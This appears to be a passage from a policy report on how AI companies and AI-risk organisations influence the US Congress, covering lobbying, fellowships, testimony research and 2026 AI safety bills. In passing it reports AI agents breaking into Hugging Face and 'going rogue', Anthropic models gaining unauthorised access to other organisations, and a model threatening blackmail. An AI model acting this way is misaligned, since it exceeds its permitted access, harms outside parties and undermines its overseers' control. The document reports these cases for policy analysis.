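On 15 May 2023, the evening before he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, Sam Altman spoke at a private dinner for about 60 members of the House. The hosts were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker that autumn.

Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, thought such evenings explained why the hearing went so smoothly for Altman. In a press article that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she contrasted his "chummy" reception with Congress's clashes with the heads of Facebook and Google. The dinner itself is an unlikely cause, because the guests were representatives and it was senators who questioned him the next day. But Altman had met senators privately too, and Blumenthal mentioned one such conversation at the hearing. Altman was also asking for regulation, which must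 have made him easier to like than an executive fighting it.

Private contact can also help a company avoid testifying. According to Issue One, the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, from a Senate hearing on children's safety planned for July 2026. Zuckerberg had already joined the White House's council of AI advisers, along with Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen.

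Speaker Johnson joined President Trump, Huang, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and other executives for lunch on 29 September 2026. Roll Call reports that he promised afterwards that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but did not commit to any legislation. He praised the industry's statement of principles instead. In the joint commitment they signed, Trump and the executives conceded that "over time" it might make sense to turn its steps into law.

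On the Senate floor that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have given a new federal board access to the most advanced models at least 45 days before release. One senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz did. He said the bill gave the board too much power and that Congress should not legislate on AI hastily.

The risk organisations' closest equivalent to the White House lunch was the briefing Sanders hosted two weeks earlier, but Sanders could not sign anything on behalf of the government.

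### Fellows, a cryptocurrency fortune and letters

Risk organisations and their donors have had more success placing people inside congressional offices. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. An office that takes a fellow gets a specialist without paying a salary. Fellows do ordinary staff work, which can include briefing a member before a hearing and suggesting witnesses.

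Critics told Politico that these fellows would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing and towards speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the rules fellows were likely to favour, such as licences, would suit leading AI companies with ties to the foundation. Horizon replied that it was not promoting any particular policy, which may well be true, and a fellow answers to the member who runs the office. But a donor can influence policy without giving instructions if the programme recruits people who already think AI could be catastrophic. Testing the criticism would require comparing offices that had a fellow with similar offices that did not.

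Companies have also funded fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and NVIDIA had helped to pay for a group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science's long-running fellowship programme. The association said that the companies had no part in choosing the fellows, and anyone who accepts that answer should probably accept Horizon's as well.

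The other large source of money is a single gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute an amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that the institute's accounts valued at about $665 million. Politico drew attention to the gift in March 2024, when the institute was pressing governments for strict rules. The criticism was that one donor had given a little-known group outsized influence. The institute says that the gift came without conditions and that Buterin has no say in how it spends the money.

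That sum is about eighteen times what the six companies spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, so not everyone on the risk side is poor. But it would be misleading to treat the gift as a lobbying budget, because it was a one-off payment in a highly volatile currency, the institute also gives grants to researchers, and American charities may spend only a limited share of their money on lobbying.

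Some groups in this field disclose much less. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* criticised Encode AI and the Secure AI Project for lobbying Republican-led states with donor money, which in the Secure AI Project's case came from donors who remain anonymous. The two groups hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties, and that many of them had approached it because the public wanted guardrails on AI. This is a fair point about demand, but it doesn't address the donors' anonymity.

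Open letters require few resources and reach more people than most testimony. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter came up at Altman's hearing, although nobody from the institute was there. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, which made it harder for either party to dismiss the statement as the other's cause.

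Constituent campaigns try to turn that sympathy into pressure on individual members. ControlAI's website, for example, helps visitors write to their representatives. A member's staff will notice a large number of these messages, but if most use the same wording, the staff may conclude that they are hearing from one campaign rather than hundreds of worried voters.

### How company money enters academic research

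Academics have official routes to policymakers that neither lobbyists nor campaigners can easily copy. Some sit on advisory bodies such as the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in a 2020 law. Its first members came from universities, companies and non-profits, with a Google executive as vice-chair. Other academics write reports that governments commission. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of governments requested after a 2023 summit in Britain. Universities also teach legislators' staff, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs a boot camp for people who work in Congress. West complained that executives encourage the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. The more legislators believe this, the more influence their staff's teachers have.

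Legislators tend to value this advice because it seems independent. Company money can affect that independence well before an academic talks to anyone in Washington. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe several ways in which it gets into research:

- Companies give grants and awards to university staff, or employ them alongside their university posts. Casper and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a large majority of the computer-science faculty it examined had at some point taken a large technology company's money or worked for one.
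- Companies do much of the research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.
- Academics found companies of their own and may go on writing about policy under their university's name.

Their example of the last is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The article did not mention that five of the seventeen also had positions at companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data businesses. A note added after publication said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what they were.

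A policymaker would have wanted to know this, but it does not make the argument wrong, and the critics identified no such tie for twelve of the authors. Casper and colleagues also compare a 2024 letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed a Californian AI safety bill, with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress that there was no need to act on tobacco without a thorough understanding. The wording is strikingly similar, but by 1965 researchers had strong evidence from patients that smoking caused cancer, and nobody can have that kind of evidence about extinction. Demanding more proof was therefore a worse excuse for delay on tobacco than on AI.

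The critics also have commitments. Krueger was on the panel where Sanders's guests agreed that warnings of extinction were not overstated. Donors concerned about AI risk fund academic work too. Open Philanthropy provided the $55 million that launched CSET at Georgetown in 2019, and it has supported Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. If grants from Microsoft or Google can influence which questions researchers study, grants from these donors can too.

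### Anthropic's two roles

Anthropic is hard to place in these comparisons because it sells AI and also warns that AI could be catastrophic. It spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and seventeen times that in the first half of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the company's main lobbying subjects, and a risk organisation could have chosen the same ones.

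Anthropic plays an even larger role in elections. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network, in early 2026 and another $20 million in late July. Amodei added $1 million of his own.

Both the lobbying and election comparisons depend on whether Anthropic is grouped with the AI companies or with the risk side. If it is grouped with the risk side, the other five companies outspent that side on lobbying by about nine to one in the first half of 2026. If it is grouped with the companies, their lead in lobbying is so large that the ratio means little, and the election figures show largely a contest between AI companies rather than one between the industry and its critics.

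Some critics agree with the second description. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that big companies don't need to capture the rules, because they created them. Anthropic does have money at stake. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for half a year. But the executives and investors behind Leading the Future, some of whom are at companies just as large, are paying to prevent strict rules, so they evidently don't expect to benefit from them.

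People at risk organisations do not treat Anthropic as one of their own either. Hashim and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Amodei had called for companies to slow down together but seemed unwilling to go first. Anthropic's money supports candidates who favour testing and oversight. Nothing suggests that it also supports the international halt that MIRI wants, so counting it on the risk side overstates support for the strongest proposals. It is probably most accurate to give Anthropic its own row, as the tables above allow, so readers can see how much depends on it.

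### Does money buy agreement?

There is good evidence that political donations help people get meetings with powerful people. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Members and senior staff in those offices were three to four times more likely to make themselves available. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's views.

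The companies are far ahead by that measure. They have hundreds of lobbyists, dinners with members and lunch with the president, while the risk organisations have a few lobbyists, some fellows and one very large gift. Public Citizen goes further, concluding that the surge of AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation". That may be true, but the number of lobbyists can't prove it, because Congress passes few laws on any divisive subject, and Cruz and Johnson had their own reasons for going slowly, including competition with China.

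Spending is a poor guide to persuasion because companies often spend more when they are in trouble. POGO links the sharp rise in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to criticism of AI from both parties and to the prospect of regulation. OpenAI's spending rose in the same months that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was turning senators against it.

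## Did the testimony change what Congress did?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their most advanced models, or get permission, before releasing them. Amodei, Bengio and Russell had asked senators for such rules in July 2023. Legislators had since drafted bills, opened an investigation and formed a caucus on AI safety, and some of this resembled what risk witnesses had proposed. But they were also reading the news, meeting lobbyists and hearing from people who worked at AI companies, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the testimony influenced them.

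### What research shows about persuading legislators

The sociologist Paul Burstein reports in *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) that publicly visible advocacy had "virtually no impact" on federal policy. He thought testimony might be different, because legislators ask for it, can question the witness, and may learn something that helps them make better policy or win re-election. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to study hearings separately.

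In *Hearing from all sides*, Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues (2015) analysed telephone interviews conducted in 2012 with 862 American state legislators. About 81 per cent described testimony as at least somewhat influential, including 18 per cent who said its influence depended on factors such as the witness's credibility or whether they had already made up their minds. Only 6 per cent said testimony changed their vote. More often it made them aware of an issue or prompted them to look into it.

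These accounts come from the politicians themselves. Few would want to admit that they ignored witnesses or that a witness changed their mind, so the accounts could overstate or understate the effect of testimony. When the legislators explained what made testimony persuasive, they most often mentioned the speaker's knowledge and credibility, and most did not connect these with the speaker's organisation. If members of Congress think the same way, Geoffrey Hinton has a large advantage over an equally well-informed but little-known witness.

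Experiments avoid the problem of self-reports. The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested the effect of giving state legislators a one-page research report on a bill and a short discussion, with about 15 minutes for four bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he says that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one of them to co-sponsor a bill. If hearings worked equally well, the fourteen House members who questioned Beall, Clark and Mahnken in June 2025 would have yielded less than one co-sponsor. Hearings are probably less effective at winning co-sponsors, since many AI hearings don't concern a particular bill.

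The experiment closest to this subject measured attention rather than support. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others, for comparison, gave only the organisation's background. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical one. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

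Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the background emails. The researchers judged the two equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well.

This makes it plausible that a vivid case, such as Clark's account of a model threatening blackmail, can hold a legislator's attention as well as expert analysis can. But the percentages are relative, so they don't show how many offices responded, and clicking on a link doesn't mean a legislator will vote for a bill. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more, so the effect might be smaller in Congress, which had held three years of AI hearings by 2026.

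Testimony could also work indirectly, by changing what voters think. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested part of this idea in many experiments, including national surveys. People rarely responded differently to a statement when told it came from testimony to Congress or a court. A hearing might still influence the public by getting a claim into the news, which these experiments did not test.

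Tracing testimony into the text of a law is harder. In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) used AI to compare a nuclear-waste bill before and after a September 2017 hearing, looking for changes that corresponded to something a speaker had said. They found such changes in the technical provisions but not in the organisational or symbolic ones. The way speakers had described the problem mattered more than their exact words. They studied only one bill and say that researchers still need to validate the AI's judgements, but their findings suggest that looking only for copied phrases could miss testimony's influence.

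### How to judge the AI cases

Their method works only for bills that a committee revised after a hearing, and few of the main bills on advanced AI have got that far. A rougher approach is to ask whether each legislative action came after the relevant testimony, whether it resembles what witnesses proposed, and whether something else explains it better. Timing is the easiest test to meet and the least informative, because a committee that invites witnesses on AI risk is usually already interested in the subject.

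| What legislators did | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | September 2023 | A statement of principles with no legal force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Introduced; groups were still lobbying on whistleblower bills in early 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; not passed |
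| House Democrats' questions to OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI replied, but not to the members' satisfaction |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | August 2026 | Introduced; not passed |
| Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 10 September 2026 | Produced one public hearing; Hawley loses his chair in January |
| Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence | 23 September 2026 | Not passed |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 19 November 2026 | Formed, with 29 members |
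| SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 | Outline only; sponsors still writing the text |

Enactment is a harsh standard for any of these, because only one or two bills in every hundred have become law in recent Congresses. They also competed with many others. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. A bill that does not pass can still show that a witness influenced its sponsor.

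### From a framework to a bill

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September 2023, after the hearings with Altman in May and with Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July. It called for a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, legal liability for companies whose AI causes harm, export controls, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

Altman had asked for a licensing agency in May and Bengio for licences in July. Amodei had urged the senators to secure the supply of chips. Blumenthal had become much keener on a new agency between the two hearings, and he later linked the framework's proposals to what witnesses had said.

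This is the strongest evidence that testimony influenced anything on the list, but it does not clearly show that risk witnesses had influence. The head of OpenAI was the first to propose licensing, and he avoided talking about extinction when he did. Blumenthal had wanted to regulate AI before the first hearing, and he would have looked for supporting quotations even if the witnesses had taught him nothing.

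Schumer's group took a softer line in its May 2024 roadmap, and Hawley and Blumenthal did not have a bill on the subject until 29 September 2025, when Hawley introduced one for them both. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part, and could not put a model into commercial use until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the programme would also collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are.

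The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. Companies that didn't comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill-tracking site Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

The bill is close to what several witnesses had proposed. Marcus, Amodei and Russell had all called for safety checks before release. The word "licence" does not appear in the bill, but the requirement would work much like one, since a company could not sell a model that failed the checks. However, the bill assigns oversight to an existing department instead of the independent body in the 2023 framework.

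The two sponsors had probably heard more testimony about advanced AI than any of their colleagues, so it could plausibly have influenced them. But Blumenthal had chosen most of the witnesses, with Hawley as his ranking member, so the hearings may have reflected what the senators already wanted. Many other things could also have influenced them over two years. Testing before release was a familiar idea by 2025, and the leading companies were already doing it voluntarily.

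Supporters of stricter rules liked the bill. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and leader of the Public First election network, called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support". His approval doesn't show that such groups shaped the bill.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, is wary of regulating AI. That referral is Legisletter's latest entry for the bill. A year later, on 15 September 2026, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

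### Whistleblowers

The insiders' hearing of September 2024 plausibly led to a bill. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid companies to punish staff who report dangerous flaws in AI systems or violations of the law. At the hearing, William Saunders and Helen Toner had shown the Senate how much it could learn from people who had left OpenAI. Hawley, who sat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, co-sponsored the bill.

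But Grassley had other reasons to introduce the bill. He has championed whistleblowers in many industries for decades. In the summer of 2024, before the hearing, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Whistleblowers also complained to federal regulators about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, and Grassley took up their complaint. The hearing may have won the bill some support, but he would very likely have introduced it anyway.

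Saunders and the signatories of the open letter belonged to the same small group of worried employees. If their campaign persuaded Grassley, the people who testified did influence Congress, though mainly by going public rather than by testifying.

### Eight days in September 2026

Much of what Congress did about loss of control happened between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September. House Democrats sent their questions in August and were also asking for hearings, so they were seeking testimony rather than reacting to it.

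The busiest period began on 9 September, three weeks before Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo testified:

- On 9 September OpenAI contacted congressional offices and urged members to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, which cites Punchbowl News.
- On 10 September Hawley's investigation of OpenAI became public. The same day Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.
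- On 14 September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.
- On 15 September came the news that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote.
- On 16 September, the day of Sanders's private briefing, two House Democrats led a bipartisan appeal to the chamber's leaders, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced.

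The hearing can't have caused any of this. It was more likely another result of the same alarm.

OpenAI's appeal makes it especially hard to credit the risk organisations. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had told senators that making developers get approval before release would be disastrous. Now Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also said it would help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities." A legislator who backed a safety bill that month could have been following the risk organisations or OpenAI, the industry's best-known company. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, since it had just suffered an embarrassing failure and had an interest in helping to write any rules that followed.

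Hawley's investigation shows how the extinction argument could reach a legislator without a hearing. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he opened it in response to OpenAI's own account of the incident. He said the company had "redacted many important details" from that account, and criticised it for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. In his letter to Altman, he also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had just publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

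In 2023 Hawley showed little interest in loss of control, even with three risk witnesses in front of him. Three years later he was citing the probability of human extinction to the head of OpenAI. He said public warnings by researchers inside the industry had changed his mind, or at least his choice of arguments, and did not mention a hearing. Those researchers would be grouped with the companies if counted by employer, but they were making the risk organisations' argument.

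The investigation began twenty days before the "Rogue AI" hearing, so Hawley held the hearing as part of an effort already under way. The witnesses may still have helped him. He had given Altman until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to answer 16 questions and provide documents, and Painter described the attack in public before that deadline.

The hearing's clearest legislative product was a bill Hawley had already planned. Roll Call reported that he used the session to promote the forthcoming bill, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, supported strict liability for the gravest harms, so the bill may closely match his testimony. Hawley could hardly have got the idea from Ohm, though he may have drawn some of the details from him.

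A week later Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles for regulating AI, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The timing and the emphasis on testing could reflect the hearing's influence, but the events of early September could explain them equally well.

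### Two bills and their stated origins

On 23 September, a week after the private briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, Sanders put forward a bill to ban superintelligence. Its aim is closer than anything else on the list to the most ambitious demands of risk organisations. MIRI wants an international halt, and in 2025 Tegmark's institute had called for a ban.

The briefing probably did not change Sanders's mind, because he had organised it himself and had already held a panel on human extinction in April with speakers who shared his concern. The risk organisations may have persuaded him earlier, in private or through their publications, but a study of hearings could not detect that influence. His colleagues have been harder to persuade. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he was still urging them to pause advanced AI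 and ban superintelligence after the November election. By then he had also declared a "national emergency" over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal force.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the easiest bill to explain because its sponsors said what prompted it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want the government to track how much AI research the leading companies' own systems do. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, they describe the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. In that July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

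The task would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. When testing a model, it could ask the company for internal figures, such as estimates of how much work AI had done without human review. It would also have to test directly whether the model could do AI research by itself.

All this closely resembles testimony. In June 2025 Beall told the House that the danger would start when an AI could build its own successors, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo centred his case on automated research. But Kokotajlo testified after Whitesides and Harrigan had introduced their bill, and Beall more than a year before it. Without the sponsors' explanation, someone comparing the texts would probably have credited Beall. That is a reason for caution about cases where no sponsor has given an explanation.

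### The caucus

Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Don Beyer of Virginia launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 members in addition to the three co-chairs, so the total is 29, including eight Republicans when Moran is counted.

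The founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Beyer also cited warnings from "leaders and researchers at the companies developing these technologies". Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned a hearing or a risk organisation.

A risk organisation's testimony is more likely to have influenced Moran than any other legislator. He questioned Beall in June 2025 and agreed that AI building its own successors was a critical red line. About a year later he and Ted Lieu wrote their bill to require a kill switch, and he then helped to found the caucus. The timing is consistent with influence, and the bill resembles a witness's proposal, but that witness was Russell, who recommended a kill switch to the Senate in 2023. Moran had also been studying AI before the hearing, and he raised the possibility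 of uncontrollable AI research in his own question. Beall may have given him a clearer way to describe a problem that already worried him, which was the most common way for testimony to matter in the nuclear-waste case.

The other members who heard Beall provide less support. Four of them asked at that hearing about AI that acts against people or escapes their control, but only Moran was among the caucus's founders. Ro Khanna and Ritchie Torres, who had asked about jobs and about winning the race to superintelligence, also joined. This is only weak evidence that the hearing was not decisive, because members join a caucus or stay out for many reasons.

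A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, hold official hearings or send a bill to the floor. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that Whitesides wants the new caucus to help refine bills and bring them to a vote, because he thinks most existing House groups concentrate on educating members or on legislation within their own parties. The caucus also plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after serious incidents. These briefings could give risk organisations and evaluators regular access to legislators, but would leave no official record.

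On the day of the launch, three members of the caucus released an outline of the most detailed House proposal so far, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require the companies building the most advanced models to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for breaking the rules. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check what the companies do. The government would also have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

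Witnesses had asked for nearly all of this. Seven weeks earlier, Hobbhahn had recommended independent evaluation and Kokotajlo had recommended more transparency. Bourgon had proposed a similar emergency power in 2023.

A law that California passed in 2025 is a more likely model for the bill. It requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and Jacobs represents a California district. Groups concerned about catastrophic risk had campaigned for that law, so their ideas may have reached the House through it. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking "experts and safety leaders" to comment on the text. Those private comments could well have more effect on the final wording than anything said at a hearing.

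### What has become law

Congress can pass AI laws when the subject is narrow or the bill mainly assigns tasks to the government. The Office of Sen. Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* counts 15 bills from the Senate's older AI caucus that have become law since 2019. Its examples include a national programme to coordinate AI research and rules for the government's own use of AI, both of which became law before ChatGPT came out. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Cruz sponsored it with Klobuchar, who had asked witnesses about fake videos in July 2023.

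The Take It Down Act addressed a harm with identifiable victims and a specific act to forbid. Bills about loss of control of AI have had neither, at least until recently, and they would place continuing duties on some of the country's most valuable companies.

Broad agreement has not been enough even for milder proposals. In December 2024, a House task force of twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans published a 273-page report with more than 80 recommendations. All 24 members endorsed 14 bills, according to Beyer, a member. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) reports him saying that some of the bills cleared committee and then stalled. The caucus he now helps lead is partly a response to such failures.

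### The Speaker and the White House

Mike Johnson, the Speaker, has great influence over which bills the House votes on. He co-hosted Altman's private dinner in 2023 but would not commit to any AI legislation after his White House lunch with the industry in September 2026. Cruz has had similar influence in the Senate. His committee holds the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and he blocked Mark Warner's attempt to pass another bill without debate. Hundreds of company lobbyists were also at work, although by September some were asking for safety rules.

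The administration has attacked both AI regulation and alarm about AI. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Axios noted that when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hold back innovation and help China.

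These attacks made it harder for Republicans to agree with a risk witness, since that could mean disagreeing with their president. This did not stop Hawley or the eight Republicans in the caucus, but they are a small minority of their party. In one sign of movement, Trump and the companies conceded in the commitment they signed in September that some of its voluntary steps might eventually become law.

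Public opinion favours the witnesses but puts little pressure on Congress. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 per cent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But hardly anyone named AI as the issue that would decide their vote in November, so a legislator can support guardrails in a speech and leave the bill in committee without losing votes over it.

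Supporters of regulation also disagree about state laws. The Senate draft that Stan described would override them, which most of the industry has wanted for years. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could go further, and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A single federal standard is the main thing Congress can offer the companies in exchange for strict rules, so they have less reason to accept a bill that leaves state laws alone. But many legislators will not give up state protections for a federal law that might be weak. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill. Painter and Kokotajlo could not have settled this disagreement by describing what OpenAI's agents had done.

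### What changes on 3 January 2027

Bills that have not become law by the end of this Congress expire, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will by then control both chambers, which will give them the power to subpoena.

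Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who choose most of the witnesses. Hakeem Jeffries, whose office already calls him Speaker-designate, will have the influence Johnson has had over what the House votes on. Cantwell, who has published principles for testing AI, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. She would replace a senator who thinks Congress should not hurry.

Subpoenas will matter most for the investigations. The House Democrats who wanted OpenAI's logs will be in the majority, and their committee chairs could subpoena the logs. In the Senate, Blumenthal led the Homeland Security committee's investigations subcommittee until January 2025. If he leads it again, he could order Altman to appear, which Hawley could not do alone in September.

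Evidence obtained by subpoena might be more useful to risk witnesses than another invitation to testify. METR could describe only what OpenAI had let it examine, but a committee could demand records of the incidents METR never saw, though OpenAI might resist.

Loss of control may not be the new majority's first concern. Hendrix and Jackson sort the investigations that legislators have announced into ten categories, and only one covers AI companies and policy. All four of their entries for 23 November concern the chip maker NVIDIA, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from Trump. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the "Rogue AI" hearing, wanted Huang and two cabinet members to testify under oath about export controls.

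An investigation of chip exports could take up the time and staff a committee would need to examine rogue agents. But because MIRI also wants tighter control of chips, the investigation could give risk organisations another way into hearings, as rivalry with China did for Beall.

Democrats will still need Republican support to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A bill that Trump opposes would need far more Republicans than the eight who founded the caucus. A milder bill that he could accept might leave out most of what the risk witnesses asked for.

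## How do other legislatures hear from risk organisations?

Daniel Kokotajlo testified about loss of control to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September 2026, the New York City Council on 5 October, and a committee of the British House of Commons on 13 October. He made much the same argument in New York as in Washington, but the three bodies choose their witnesses differently, and their powers to act on testimony differ even more.

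### New York City asks for a number

Council speaker Julie Menin called the hearing to consider a package of AI bills. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) lists proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, to require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines companies pay.

Three former insiders testified: Kokotajlo; Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had helped to prompt Sanders's private briefing; and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon came voluntarily and that the council subpoenaed the other two, which it rarely does. Both men were willing to criticise the industry in public, so the council may have subpoenaed them for their own protection.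 A former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement is safer if the law requires an answer.

Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo were blunter than the witnesses in Washington. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and said this could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Kokotajlo compared the companies' safety fixes to "duct tape that will fall off later".

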